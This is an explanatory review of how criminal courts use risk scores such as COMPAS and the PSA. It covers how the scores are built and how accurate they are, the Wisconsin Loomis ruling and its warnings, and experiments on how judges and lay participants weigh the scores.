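# Risk scores in criminal decisions: do procedural safeguards limit their influence?

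## How a risk score reaches a judge or police officer, and how its influence is measured

A risk score is a number or category, computed from recorded facts about a person, that estimates the chance of a future event, such as a missed court date, a new arrest or a second attack on the same victim. Criminal courts and police forces in the United States and Europe use such scores when they decide whom to hold, release or protect. A judge or an officer normally still makes the decision. Safeguards are rules or procedures meant to keep the score from deciding a case by itself or from misleading the person who decides. It is hard to establish how far they limit the score's influence, because court files don't record what the same judge would have done without it.

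Risk scores are most commonly used in bail decisions. After an arrest, a judge decides, often within minutes, the conditions for releasing the defendant until trial, including whether to require money as security. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which about two thirds of the US counties that answered used a risk tool at this stage. Judges also see scores at sentencing, and parole boards see them when they consider early release. Police use them too, for example to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again.

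### From recorded facts to a category

Most tools work like a checklist. Their developers use records of past cases to find which facts tended to go with later arrests or missed court dates, then give each fact a number of points, called its weight, based on how strong the link is. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, found that most instruments now in use rely on this older kind of statistics and that machine learning is rare. An invented table shows how the points work.

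| Recorded fact | Points if yes |
|---|---|
| Another charge was pending at the time of arrest | 3 |
| Missed a court date in the past two years | 2 |
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 |
| Has a previous conviction | 1 |
| Has no steady job or other income | 1 |

Totals of 0 to 2 count as low risk, 3 to 5 as moderate and 6 to 9 as high. Peter, an invented defendant, is 24, has a job and is under arrest for shoplifting. He already had another charge pending (3 points), missed a court date last spring (2) and has one old conviction (1). His total of 6 makes him "high risk". Without the old conviction, he would have 5 points and a "moderate" label. A judge who hears only the label cannot tell Peter from someone with 9 points. The table also has no row for the reason he missed court, which might have been a night in hospital.

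Real tools differ mainly in how many rows they have and how they group the totals. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a nine-factor bail tool that researchers have tested in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Its missed-court score includes 4 points for two or more missed dates in the past two years, but only 1 point for older ones. The tool then sorts totals of 0 to 7 into six groups. Its developers put people with 3 and 4 points in the same group because both missed court about equally often (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026, *Evidence to Move Forward*).

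The cutoff is the score at which the category changes, and choosing it is a policy decision. If a court detains everyone above the cutoff, lowering it produces more false positives (people the court detains who would not have offended) and fewer false negatives (people who go free and then offend). Statistics can show how many of each to expect, but not how many false positives are worth accepting to avoid one false negative.

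### How well the scores predict

Researchers usually grade a tool by its AUC, or "area under the curve". For a tool that predicts missed court dates, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen released defendant who missed court has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. A tool with an AUC of 0.65 ranks about 65 in 100 such pairs correctly. The AUC does not depend on where the cutoffs are set, so it is useful for comparing tools.

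The review by Desmarais and colleagues found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools. For sentencing tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a wider range, 0.57 to 0.75, in studies with more than 500 people. In recent local tests, the PSA's AUCs were near the pretrial range for missed court dates and new arrests, but well below it for violence. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, examined 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico and got 0.713 for missed court dates, 0.678 for new crime and 0.584 for violent crime. In Multnomah County, Oregon, Lovins and Magnuson got 0.633, 0.658 and 0.524 for the same outcomes. The county had already decided not to show judges the tool's violence flag, and the violence result supports that decision because it is close to chance (0.5).

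The labels attached to these numbers deserve some suspicion, because sources describe the same AUC differently. Advancing Pretrial's *PSA Research Summary* (2021), from a project that supports courts using the tool, labels an AUC of 0.55 "fair". Lovins and Magnuson class it as weak evidence of prediction, and it falls below "poor", the lowest band on the scale that Severson and colleagues apply.

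Outcome rates are easier to interpret. In New Mexico, 90% of defendants with the lowest risk score for missing court came to court, against 48.5% of those with the highest, so the score does help predict who will appear. But a judge who had detained everyone in the highest-scoring group to prevent missed dates would have been wrong about nearly half of them. Almost all such figures are also limited because researchers can observe misconduct only among people a judge released, and because rearrests depend partly on where police are looking.

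### From a score to an action

A recommendation is an action, such as "release without money bail", that officials choose to attach to a score. Severson and colleagues point out that identical PSA scores can lead to different release conditions in different places, because each jurisdiction writes its own table for converting scores into recommendations. In Multnomah County, the score informs how closely the county monitors people whom a judge has agreed to release, but judges do not use it to decide on release. Monitoring ranges from no reporting duty to weekly phone calls and perhaps a monthly visit.

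Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, arranges the possible settings as a ladder, from least to most reliant on the tool:

1. No score. The judge has only the file and whatever people say about the case.
2. Score alone. The judge also learns the number or category, with no advice on what to do about it.
3. Score with recommendation. The judge hears a proposed action and may override it, that is, depart from what the tool recommends. Sometimes the recommendation is also a default, the outcome that applies unless the judge acts to depart from it.
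4. Binding rule. The score fixes the outcome.

Much of the enthusiasm for these tools comes from comparing judges who decide without them to algorithms that decide alone. One well-known simulation, which Albright cites, estimated that jail populations could fall by 42% with no rise in crime if an algorithm made every bail decision. Courts mostly use the tools to advise judges, so any such gain depends on whether judges follow the advice.

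Many courts introduce risk scores and recommendations on the same day, so the step from one to the other is also easy to miss. Albright argues that adding a recommendation has its own effect, because a judge who follows a recommendation to release someone can share the blame if that person is arrested again, even when the recommendation adds no new information about the risk.

### What the safeguards are supposed to prevent

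Five kinds of safeguard recur in courts, police forces and statutes.

| Safeguard | What it requires | What it is supposed to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | A notice of the tool's limits accompanies the score, as Wisconsin requires for COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula | Judges trusting the score more than its accuracy justifies |
| Disclosure | The person learns the score, and ideally the facts and weights behind it | Errors that nobody can find or contest |
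| Human final decision | A judge or officer decides and may override | Bad outcomes in cases with unusual facts that the tool does not record |
| Reasons for departure | Whoever overrides must explain why | Arbitrary or careless overrides |
| Ban on sole reliance | The law forbids decisions that rest on the score alone, as European Union law does for some decisions | A person losing liberty to a calculation that no one has examined |

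People who favour risk assessment tools also support most of these safeguards. In *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) say that defendants should receive the full scoring and a chance to contest it, and that no release decision should rest on a score alone. The Brookings policy paper *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* recommends that a human always decide and that judges explain in detail whenever they deviate from the tool's assessment.

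The last proposal, a duty to explain departures from the score, differs from a warning or a ban on sole reliance because it restricts the judge rather than the use of the score. A judge who agrees with the tool has nothing to explain, while one who disagrees must give at least a sentence of justification and may be exposed if the case goes wrong. The duty may well improve overrides, but it also gives judges a reason to make fewer of them, so it will probably raise the tool's influence.

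Two opposite fears about how people respond to machines underlie the whole list. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. A judge with automation bias would hold Peter as high risk even with the hospital letter in front of her. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount a machine's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. A remedy for one can worsen the other, since a judge who has read a page of warnings may then ignore a score that would have helped her avoid a mistake. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see little sign of over-reliance among judges so far and describe the tools' effect on bail and sentencing decisions as "at most" modest. Albright found a larger effect in Kentucky, where the state added a recommendation to a score that judges could already consult.

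### Agreement and influence

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the decision matches the tool's recommendation, whatever the reason. Influence is the difference between decisions made with the score or recommendation and decisions made in the same cases without it. Reports on risk tools often give the agreement rate but not the influence, which readers cannot infer from it.

Suppose a tool makes recommendations in 100 cases. A judge who never saw them would match 66, because she reads much the same criminal record that the score is based on. When she sees them, she matches 72, so the tool has raised her agreement rate by 6 percentage points. A second judge would match 20 without seeing the recommendations and matches 50 when he sees them. His agreement rate is lower than hers, but the tool has raised it by 30 points, five times as much.

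Even the 6 points are a net figure. The first judge may have switched towards the tool in ten cases and away from it in four, perhaps because the label irritated her or drew her attention to something in the file. The tool would then have changed the outcome for fourteen defendants.

Correlations can mislead in the same way. ProPublica, a news organisation that investigated COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, noted that people with higher scores spent slightly longer in jail before trial, but said this could have many causes besides the scores' influence on judges. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin quote this remark to support a general rule that measuring a tool's effect on decisions requires comparing them with decisions made without it.

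### Three ways to measure influence

A judge cannot decide the same case afresh both with and without the score. Researchers therefore have to compare cases decided with the score to other cases decided without it.

Random assignment is the most direct way to measure a score's influence. A coin toss or its equivalent determines whether the judge receives the score in each case. The two sets of cases are then alike on average, in both measured and unmeasured ways, so any difference in decisions beyond what chance would produce is due to the score. The method needs many cases. With 500 in each set and agreement of 66% and 72%, the 6-point difference has a margin of error of nearly 6 points either way, so the true effect could be close to zero or close to 12 points. Leakage is also a risk, because a judge who sees scores in half her cases may start to think in the tool's terms in the other half.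 Such trials are rare in courts. Besides the Dane County trial, there is a second trial of the PSA in Utah. *Triage Score* (2026) uses the Utah trial to compare judges alone, judges with the tool, and the tool alone.

Without a randomised experiment, researchers can estimate a label's effect by comparing people just below and just above a cutoff. In the invented table, people with 5 points and people with 6 differ little in risk, but the judge is told "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other. If each extra point normally lowers the release rate by about 3 percentage points, but the rate drops by 15 percentage points between 5 and 6, the additional 12 are the effect of the label. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff. If a recommendation also starts or stops there, the drop combines its effect with the label's.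 The result applies only to people near the cutoff, such as Peter, with 6 points, and not to someone with 0 or 9. It also compares one label with another, so it doesn't show what would happen if the judge had no score at all.

A before-and-after comparison measures how release rates differ before and after a rule change. It is weak evidence on its own because release rates also change for other reasons, so researchers add a group that the rule change did not affect. For example, a court might begin to recommend release for low and moderate scores while making no recommendation for high scores. If release then rises from 40% to 55% in the low and moderate groups and from 20% to 24% in the high group, the 4-point rise among high scores is attributed to other causes, and the remaining 11 points are counted as the effect of the recommendation. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes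 that release rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the recommendation. Researchers check whether the rates moved together in the months before the change, but this check cannot rule out a second reform that took effect on the same day and affected only one of the groups.

Albright combines the last two methods by comparing the jump at a cutoff before and after a recommendation was introduced. The comparison removes anything that produced the same jump in both periods, including the label, and leaves the effect of the recommendation on people near the cutoff.

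All three methods measure how far decisions moved. It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved, especially when a judge overrides the tool. If she releases someone against its advice, researchers can later check whether that person came back to court, but if she detains someone the tool would have released, no one can observe how he would have behaved. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The records of released people with the same score are an unreliable substitute, because the judge may have detained him for a reason that she could see and the tool did not record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add a second difficulty, which is worst at sentencing. Judges there also weigh punishment and deterrence, so a decision that looks like a poor prediction may not have been a prediction.

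## Wisconsin: written warnings on a secret score

Appeal judges also have to work out how much a score influenced a decision, but they have only the hearing transcript and whatever the sentencing judge says afterwards. They cannot assign cases at random or compare defendants on either side of a cutoff. Wisconsin's highest court faced this problem in 2016, when a man challenged his prison sentence because the judge had cited COMPAS, the commercial score with a secret formula. The court upheld the sentence but required written warnings in every presentence report that includes a COMPAS score.

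### The Loomis sentence

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) arose from a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car and charged him with five offences: recklessly endangering safety, trying to flee a traffic officer, driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, and two counts of illegal gun possession. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to the fleeing and vehicle charges. The prosecution dropped the other three, but the plea agreement let the judge consider them at sentencing.

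A corrections officer then prepared a presentence report, the background file that a judge reads before sentencing, and attached a COMPAS assessment. Northpointe (now Equivant) designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. The assessment draws on the person's criminal file and an interview. Its three bars show the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, each on a scale of 1 to 10. Loomis's risk was high on all three.

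The corrections department had already warned in the report that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless listed the three high scores among the "factors in determining the appropriate sentence". The judge told Loomis that the assessment identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime and because Loomis's history, his conduct under earlier supervision and the risk tools "suggest that you're extremely high risk to re-offend". He imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. The maximum for the two charges was seventeen and a half years.

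Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about prison and that judges do not know which population the tool compares a defendant with. The judge refused, saying he had used the score to corroborate his own findings and that without it "the sentence would have been exactly the same".

### Three claims about due process

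On appeal, Loomis argued that using the score had violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He objected on grounds of accuracy, individualised sentencing and gender.

Defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and Loomis argued that he could not check a score whose weights Northpointe kept secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court answered that he had seen the same report as the judge and could correct the facts in it. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests. Being able to correct those answers protects a defendant against a clerk's mistake, but it covers only the inputs. If the report had listed an arrest that never happened, Loomis could not have shown how much lower his score should have been.

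He also argued that a judge cannot fit a sentence to one person using a score built on group data. The justices partly agreed. They accepted that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual, and said a sentence based mainly on the score would raise constitutional problems. But they thought the score gave the judge fuller information when it was one factor among several. They noted that the state's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases, and they expected judges to use the same discretion.

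Loomis and the state disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each person with others of the same sex. The court did not need to settle this. It held that a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both men and women, because men reoffend more often than women, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender.

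### What judges may and may not do with the score

The ruling set limits on the score as well as requiring warnings about it.

| Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|
| Helping to divert low-risk offenders from prison to an alternative | Determining whether an offender goes to prison |
| Serving as one factor in judging whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community | Serving as the determinative factor in that judgment |
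| Informing the conditions of probation and supervision, and responses to violations | Determining how severe the sentence is |

The judge must also explain which factors other than the score independently support the sentence. Judges must do this even when they agree with the score, so the requirement gives them no reason to follow it, unlike a duty to explain departures from a tool.

The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate. If a judge decides, partly because of a high score, that someone cannot live safely under supervision, the judge has in practice decided to send that person to prison. The limit then depends on what "determinative" means. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify this in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS, meaning weigh it with other factors, but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it. Yet if the other factors are evenly balanced,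 even a score given little weight can decide the case.

The written advisement must list these limits and should add five cautions:

1. Northpointe has invoked its ownership of COMPAS to keep secret how the tool weighs facts and calculates scores.
2. The scores rest on group data, so they identify groups of high-risk offenders and not a particular high-risk individual.
3. Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
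4. The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study checking it on Wisconsin's population. Users must keep monitoring and recalibrating such tools as populations change.
5. Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Judges must receive these warnings but need not respond to them. Justice Abrahamson, who also wrote separately, would have required every sentencing judge to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. The court told officials to update the warnings as new research appeared.

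### Would the sentence have been the same?

The Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that the sentencing judge had given the score "little or no weight". It based this on his citing other factors and his later statement that he would have passed the same sentence without the score.

The other factors show that the judge could have justified the sentence without the scores, but he might not have chosen it without them. The maximum was seventeen and a half years, so the same crimes and record could have supported five, six or seven years in prison. If the high scores had moved him from five years to six, the transcript could read exactly as it does now.

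The judge's later statement about what would have happened without the score is weak evidence. He made it while rejecting a request to undo his own sentence, and he could not decide the case again as if he had never seen the score. He also said that the score had "reinforced" his view of Loomis. Confirmation usually makes people more confident, and a judge who is more confident that a man is dangerous may well impose a longer sentence.

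He may still have been right. Besides the 12 arrests, the report recorded at least five returns to custody from parole and four new charges or arrests while on probation. A judge who saw only that record would probably also have considered the risk high, in which case the score matched his own view and had no effect. The court file is consistent with both accounts.

Wisconsin courts have treated such statements more warily in other cases. In *State v. Travis* (2013), the state's supreme court held that a judge's later denial does not settle whether the judge relied on inaccurate information, and that once a judge has relied on it, it is irrelevant that other facts might have justified the sentence. The Wisconsin Court of Appeals' *State v. Paul S. Schraven* (2024) quotes both rules. The *Loomis* majority cited *Travis* for the right to accurate information but did not apply either rule. The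 cases can be distinguished, because *Travis* concerned information known to be false and Loomis never showed that his score was wrong, but the secrecy of the formula was one reason he could not.

Defendants have since found it harder to prove that an improper factor affected their sentence. The Wisconsin Court of Appeals' *State v. Alfonzo Morales* (2025) applied a 2022 precedent under which a defendant must show that an improper factor was "the sole cause of a harsher sentence". *Morales* concerned a defendant's silence, but if courts apply the same test to a forbidden use of COMPAS, hardly any defendant will be able to meet it. This is because *Loomis* requires judges to state reasons independent of the score, and those reasons are evidence that the score was not the sole cause.

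### Can a warning change the weight a judge gives a score?

The best-known criticism of the advisement is *State v. Loomis*, a 2017 *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case. Its central argument is that telling judges to be sceptical does not tell them how sceptical to be. The third caution mentions "questions" about minority offenders but cites no study or figures. ProPublica had reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate for white defendants, though Northpointe disputed the analysis. A judge who reads only the caution cannot tell whether to discount a high score slightly or ignore it, and might even discount it too much.

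The comment adds that judges lack the knowledge to make the adjustment themselves. The supreme court's hearing supports this. Abrahamson wrote that the justices repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. They had also refused to let Northpointe file a brief, although, she wrote, "the court needed all the help it could get". A trial judge with a one-page notice has less help than the justices had.

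Finally, the comment argues that judges are under pressure to rely on these tools. Legislatures and professional bodies encourage their use, and people tend to give expert-looking numbers more weight than other evidence. People also anchor, meaning that their later estimates move towards a number they have seen, even when they know it is unreliable. A judge who had four years in mind might settle on five after seeing three high bars, and sincerely believe that the bars made no difference. The comment recommends excluding secret tools, or restricting them until more research exists.

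Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, praised the ruling as unusually sophisticated but had a similar doubt. He told ProPublica in 2016 that, other things being equal, a defendant with a high score would be "much less likely" to get a minimum sentence or avoid prison, whatever the court said about determinative factors.

These predictions come mostly from research on other kinds of judgment, and nobody had tested them on the advisement. One discouraging example is *Loomis*, where the presentence report already carried the department's warning against using scores to decide on prison, and the judge still cited the score when he ruled out probation. The supreme court took the printed warning as proof that he knew the limits, but his use of the score could equally suggest that printed warnings do little. Small effects would also be likely, but less alarming, if Dyevre and Shahvaroughi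 are right that judges seldom over-rely on these tools, because the warnings would then have little to correct.

The strongest defence of the ruling is that judges without a score still predict who will reoffend, and the justices pointed out that such predictions have often rested on intuition. Nobody can test a judge's intuition against a sample of past cases, but the defence can challenge a written score, as Loomis's expert did. Besides requiring warnings, the ruling barred some uses of the score and required judges to give reasons independent of it. The justices were also deciding only what the constitution demands at a minimum, and Loomis's own lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if it had never mentioned COMPAS. These are good reasons to let judges see the score, but they do not show that the five cautions change how judges use it.

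### What the secrecy hid, and what outsiders worked out

Northpointe published the general form of its formulas but not the weights. In its documentation, the violence score looks roughly like this, where each w stands for a secret weight:

violence score = − (w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × problems with education and work) + (w₅ × history of breaking supervision rules)

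The last three items are totals from a questionnaire. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, count 137 variables, some of them subjective, such as how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. With so many entries, mistakes are likely and hard to spot. The researchers found people in Broward County, Florida, with long criminal records and low scores, but could not tell whether those scores were errors or the formula working as intended.

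The researchers also tested the formula itself. According to its documentation, each extra year of age should lower the score by the same amount. They looked at people who had no known earlier record and whose first arrest was the current one, because the other items should add nothing to these people's scores. The relationship between age and score should therefore have been a straight line, but it was not. The raw violence score fell by about 0.2 points a year until the age of 22, by 0.07 a year until about 35 and by 0.025 a year from the late forties. Only the company could confirm this finding. If it is right, the documentation was wrong, and so was one of ProPublica's conclusions about race, which assumed a straight line. Secrecy therefore also makes it harder to settle the "questions" in the third caution.

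In a second study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) used 4,020 pretrial cases from the same county to examine which facts account for the differences between people's scores.

| Facts used to predict the COMPAS violence score | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|
| Age alone | 57% |
| Criminal history and current charge | about 20% |
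| Gender and race | 10% |
| Age and number of earlier arrests | 68% |
| All seven factors available | 72% |

Age alone explained 27% of the variation in general reoffending scores. People often round the 57% figure for violence scores to 60% and describe it as the part of the score that comes from age, as Sawyer (2018) does in *Breaking open the "black box"*, written for the Prison Policy Initiative, a research and advocacy group. The figure measures how much of the difference between defendants' scores their ages predict, not how much of any one person's score is due to age. Another popular claim, that 18-year-olds score twice as high as 40-year-olds, depends on the five points that Stevenson and Slobogin added to every score because the raw scores were negative. Adding a different number would have produced a different ratio.

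The 57% may also overstate the direct weight of age. Young people are more often unemployed, for example, and the team had no employment data, so some of the weight attributed to age may belong to work history. Rudin and colleagues warn against this kind of error in reconstructions from limited data. Stevenson and Slobogin reply that it makes little practical difference, because young people get much higher scores either way. That is a fair reply about the judge's problem, but it would not help someone who wanted to correct the formula.

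### How a judge can count youth twice

Age can count both for and against a defendant at sentencing. Young people reoffend more often, which is a reason to confine them if the aim is to prevent crime. They are also more impulsive and more easily influenced, so courts often blame them less and give them shorter sentences. A judge may reasonably consider both, provided she knows she is doing so.

Stevenson and Slobogin invent two defendants to show how a score can interfere. James, 18, is charged with marijuana possession. He has a similar charge pending and once missed a court date. Carl, 40, is charged with aggravated assault. He has convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine, and has spent two years in prison. They could well receive the same COMPAS violence score, though James's would be due mostly to his age and Carl's to what he has done.

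Suppose James's judge shortens his sentence because he is young, then reads that he is at high risk of violent reoffending. She takes this to mean that he has a violent character, so she restores the time or adds more. She has now treated his youth first as a reason for leniency and then as a sign of bad character, without knowing it, because nobody told her that his age contributed to the label. If she had known, she might still have decided that his age made him a greater risk, but she could have weighed that openly against his reduced blame.

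The justices quoted a corrections department note explaining that an offender who is young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and failures under supervision, will score medium or high for violence even without having committed a violent offence. They used the note to illustrate the limits of group data, but none of the five cautions mentions age.

A better notice would be easy to write. Stevenson and Slobogin suggest giving the judge the three facts that contributed most to the person's score. For James, these would be his age, the pending charge and the missed court date. Northpointe could supply them without revealing the whole formula. Publishing the formula might achieve less, since judges would still have to study it. In Virginia, where the scoring sheets are public, only 29% of judges in a survey said they were very familiar with their tool. Laboratory experiments can test whether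 short explanations change decisions, and Virginia's sentencing records can be used to check how judges treat young defendants in practice.

### How a rank becomes "high risk"

The bars on a COMPAS report show how a person ranks within a comparison group, not the probability that the person will reoffend. The group may depend on gender and on whether its members were in prison, in jail or on probation. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. If the ten scores divide the group evenly, about three in ten members are labeled "high risk", however often the group reoffends.

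Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2025), in *Code is law*, examined what would happen if a judge used these scores as a strict rule for detention. They took 1,440 defendants from the Broward County data and checked who had reoffended within two years. Detaining everyone with a score of 4 or more would have produced 577 false positives and 73 false negatives. A cutoff of 7 would have produced 239 false positives and 275 false negatives, and a cutoff of 9 would have produced the fewest errors overall. The bar chart does not show that a judge who treats "medium" as a reason for detention accepts many more wrongful detentions than wrongful releases.

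Engel and colleagues call the result a bias against defendants. That term fits only if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, which they say legislators should decide. The study also models a hypothetical judge who follows the score mechanically in bail cases, so its figures don't measure what Wisconsin's sentencing judges did. Still, the study identifies a gap in the advisement. A company chose where "medium" and "high" begin, and the five cautions don't include that fact or the mistakes that result from each cutoff.

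### Since 2016

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, so the Wisconsin ruling stood. It remains a standard reference, and *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) lists it first among court decisions on these tools. Wisconsin judges still receive COMPAS predictions, according to the abstract of *Code is law*.

In the Schraven case, the judge went against a low score. Schraven had repeatedly sexually assaulted a child soon after leaving prison. When he was released in 2021, a risk tool had rated him "low" for both general reoffending (3) and violence (1). The appeal decision does not name the tool. The judge acknowledged the scores but said he thought there "absolutely" was a risk, and imposed 30 years in prison. The scores apparently did not outweigh the facts of the crime. The case also shows a gap in the safeguard. There was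 no presentence report, and the scores reached the judge in a letter from the defence lawyer. Because the *Loomis* advisement is part of presentence reports, a COMPAS score that arrived in the same way would not have to carry it.

No field study appears to have tested whether the warnings changed any sentences. With sentencing files linked to COMPAS scores, researchers could check whether the gap in sentences between people with similar records but different scores narrowed after July 2016, as it should have if the warnings weakened the scores' influence. They would have trouble separating the effect of the warnings from that of the ban on certain uses of the scores and the duty to give independent reasons, because the court announced all three on the same day.

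## Laboratory experiments: what changes how people use a score

Experiments make it easy to measure a score's influence, because researchers can give many people the same case file and randomly choose who also sees a score, or a score with a warning. A real sentencing, such as Loomis's, can't be repeated without the COMPAS scores. Most of the experiments use members of the public, who predict what real defendants went on to do, so it is less clear whether judges would react in the same way.

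### How far a score moves people

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants whom US courts had released before trial, and estimated the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again. A randomly chosen group of participants also saw the prediction of a risk tool, which the researchers had built to resemble those in use (AUC 0.67).

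Participants earned more when their estimates were closer to the outcome. The payment was 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a defendant who failed and 0 for one who did not. For example, a participant who estimated 20% for a defendant who did not fail earned 0.96, while one who estimated 50% earned 0.75 whatever the outcome.

| Who made the prediction | Average accuracy | False positive rate, with a cutoff of 50% |
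|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The score helped, but most participants would have done better by copying it. Green and Chen also calculated that the score moved people's estimates, on average, 0.61 of the way from what they would have been without it to the tool's estimate. For example, if people without the score put a defendant's risk at 30% and the tool's estimate is 50%, people who see the score will put the risk at about 42%.

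The effect looks much smaller when people must answer yes or no. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked 103 Americans, most of whom had served on a jury, whether each of 50 defendants from Broward County would commit a crime within two years. After answering, participants saw a computer program's answer and a note that the program was correct for 68% of defendants, and they could then change their own answer. They changed 390 of 5,150 answers (7.6%), switching to the program's answer in 340 cases and away from it in 50.

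Participants' answers matched the advice 71.7% of the time before they saw it and 77.3% afterward, so the final rate alone could make their reliance on it look heavier than it was. Accuracy rose only from 60.2% to 61.6%. These figures imply that about 230 of the changes corrected a mistake and about 160 introduced one.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues describe the effect as biased towards leniency, because participants switched to "will not reoffend" twice as often as to "will reoffend". But participants had started out harsher than the program, so in most disagreements the program's prediction was the more lenient one. After subtracting switches away from the program's advice, the advice removed 210 of 1,149 disagreements (18%) when the program predicted no new crime and 80 of 309 (26%) when it predicted one, so the harsher advice was more persuasive by this measure.

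The results of the two experiments, 0.61 and 7.6%, are closer than they look. A person's estimate can move from 20% to 40% without changing their yes-or-no answer, and people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have just given. A judge choosing between release and detention also faces a threshold, so a score can change her views of defendants considerably without changing most of her decisions.

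### One score, unequal effects

*Disparate Interactions* found that when the score predicted a higher risk than people did unaided, it influenced their estimates more for black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54). When it predicted a lower risk, its influence was about 0.6 for both groups. The gap is small in percentage points. The score raised estimates by an average of 7.5 points for black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. In a comparison across defendants, that difference could be due to chance, but a separate analysis of every individual prediction found a similar gap that was unlikely to be due to chance.

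Participants also predicted a higher risk than the score more often for black defendants (30% of predictions) than for white defendants (22%). The defendant's race did not explain these departures from the score once Green and Chen accounted for criminal records. Participants added risk for earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which the tool had already counted, and black defendants had more of these on average. This is the same kind of error as counting a young defendant's age twice, and a person could make it without thinking about race.

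In a later experiment, the same two researchers found that seeing a score also made people give risk more weight in their decisions, without noticing it. Bail and sentencing both require a judge to weigh risk against other things, such as liberty or blame, so a score could improve her prediction and still worsen her decision.

An experiment with real judges supports the same conclusion. In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) gave 340 judges with sentencing experience a written case about a man convicted of a drug offence. Each judge read one of four versions and chose probation, jail or prison. The versions varied whether the defendant was a casual construction labourer who had left high school early or a computer technician with a degree, and whether the file included risk assessment information. Palo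 Alto University's digest of the study, *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, gives the probability that a judge would choose jail or prison.

| | Poorer defendant | Richer defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Without risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| With risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% |

The same information raised the poorer man's chance of incarceration by about 15 percentage points and lowered the richer man's by about the same amount. If the four groups were equal in size, the overall incarceration rate was just under 53% with or without the information, so comparing only the overall rates would have hidden its influence on judges.

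Skeem and her colleagues think that poverty can make a defendant seem both less to blame for a past crime and more likely to commit another. Without a score, the judges may have thought mainly about blame. The risk information may have turned their attention to future crime, where poverty made the defendant look worse. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure what the judges were thinking, and the researchers had tentatively expected no such reversal. They had chosen a case with a moderate to high risk of reoffending, in which either probation or incarceration was reasonable. The effect is probably weaker in real courtrooms, where judges have fuller files and meet the defendant.

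### Explanations, feedback and a first guess

Later in 2019, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested several ways of presenting a score to see whether a better presentation helps people use it well. They again recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, 1,156 in all, and each predicted the outcomes of 40 defendants under one of six conditions. The researchers graded accuracy as before and also checked whether people relied more on the score in cases where it was closer to the outcome, as a good user of advice would.

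| What participants saw | Accuracy | Reliance where the score was closer to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | Does not apply |
| The score | 0.774 | Lower |
| The score, already filled in as their answer | No clear difference from the score alone | No clear difference |
| The score, with an explanation | No clear difference from the score alone | Lower |
| The score, then the true outcome after each answer | 0.751 | Lower |
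| The score, after making their own estimate | 0.782 | No clear difference |

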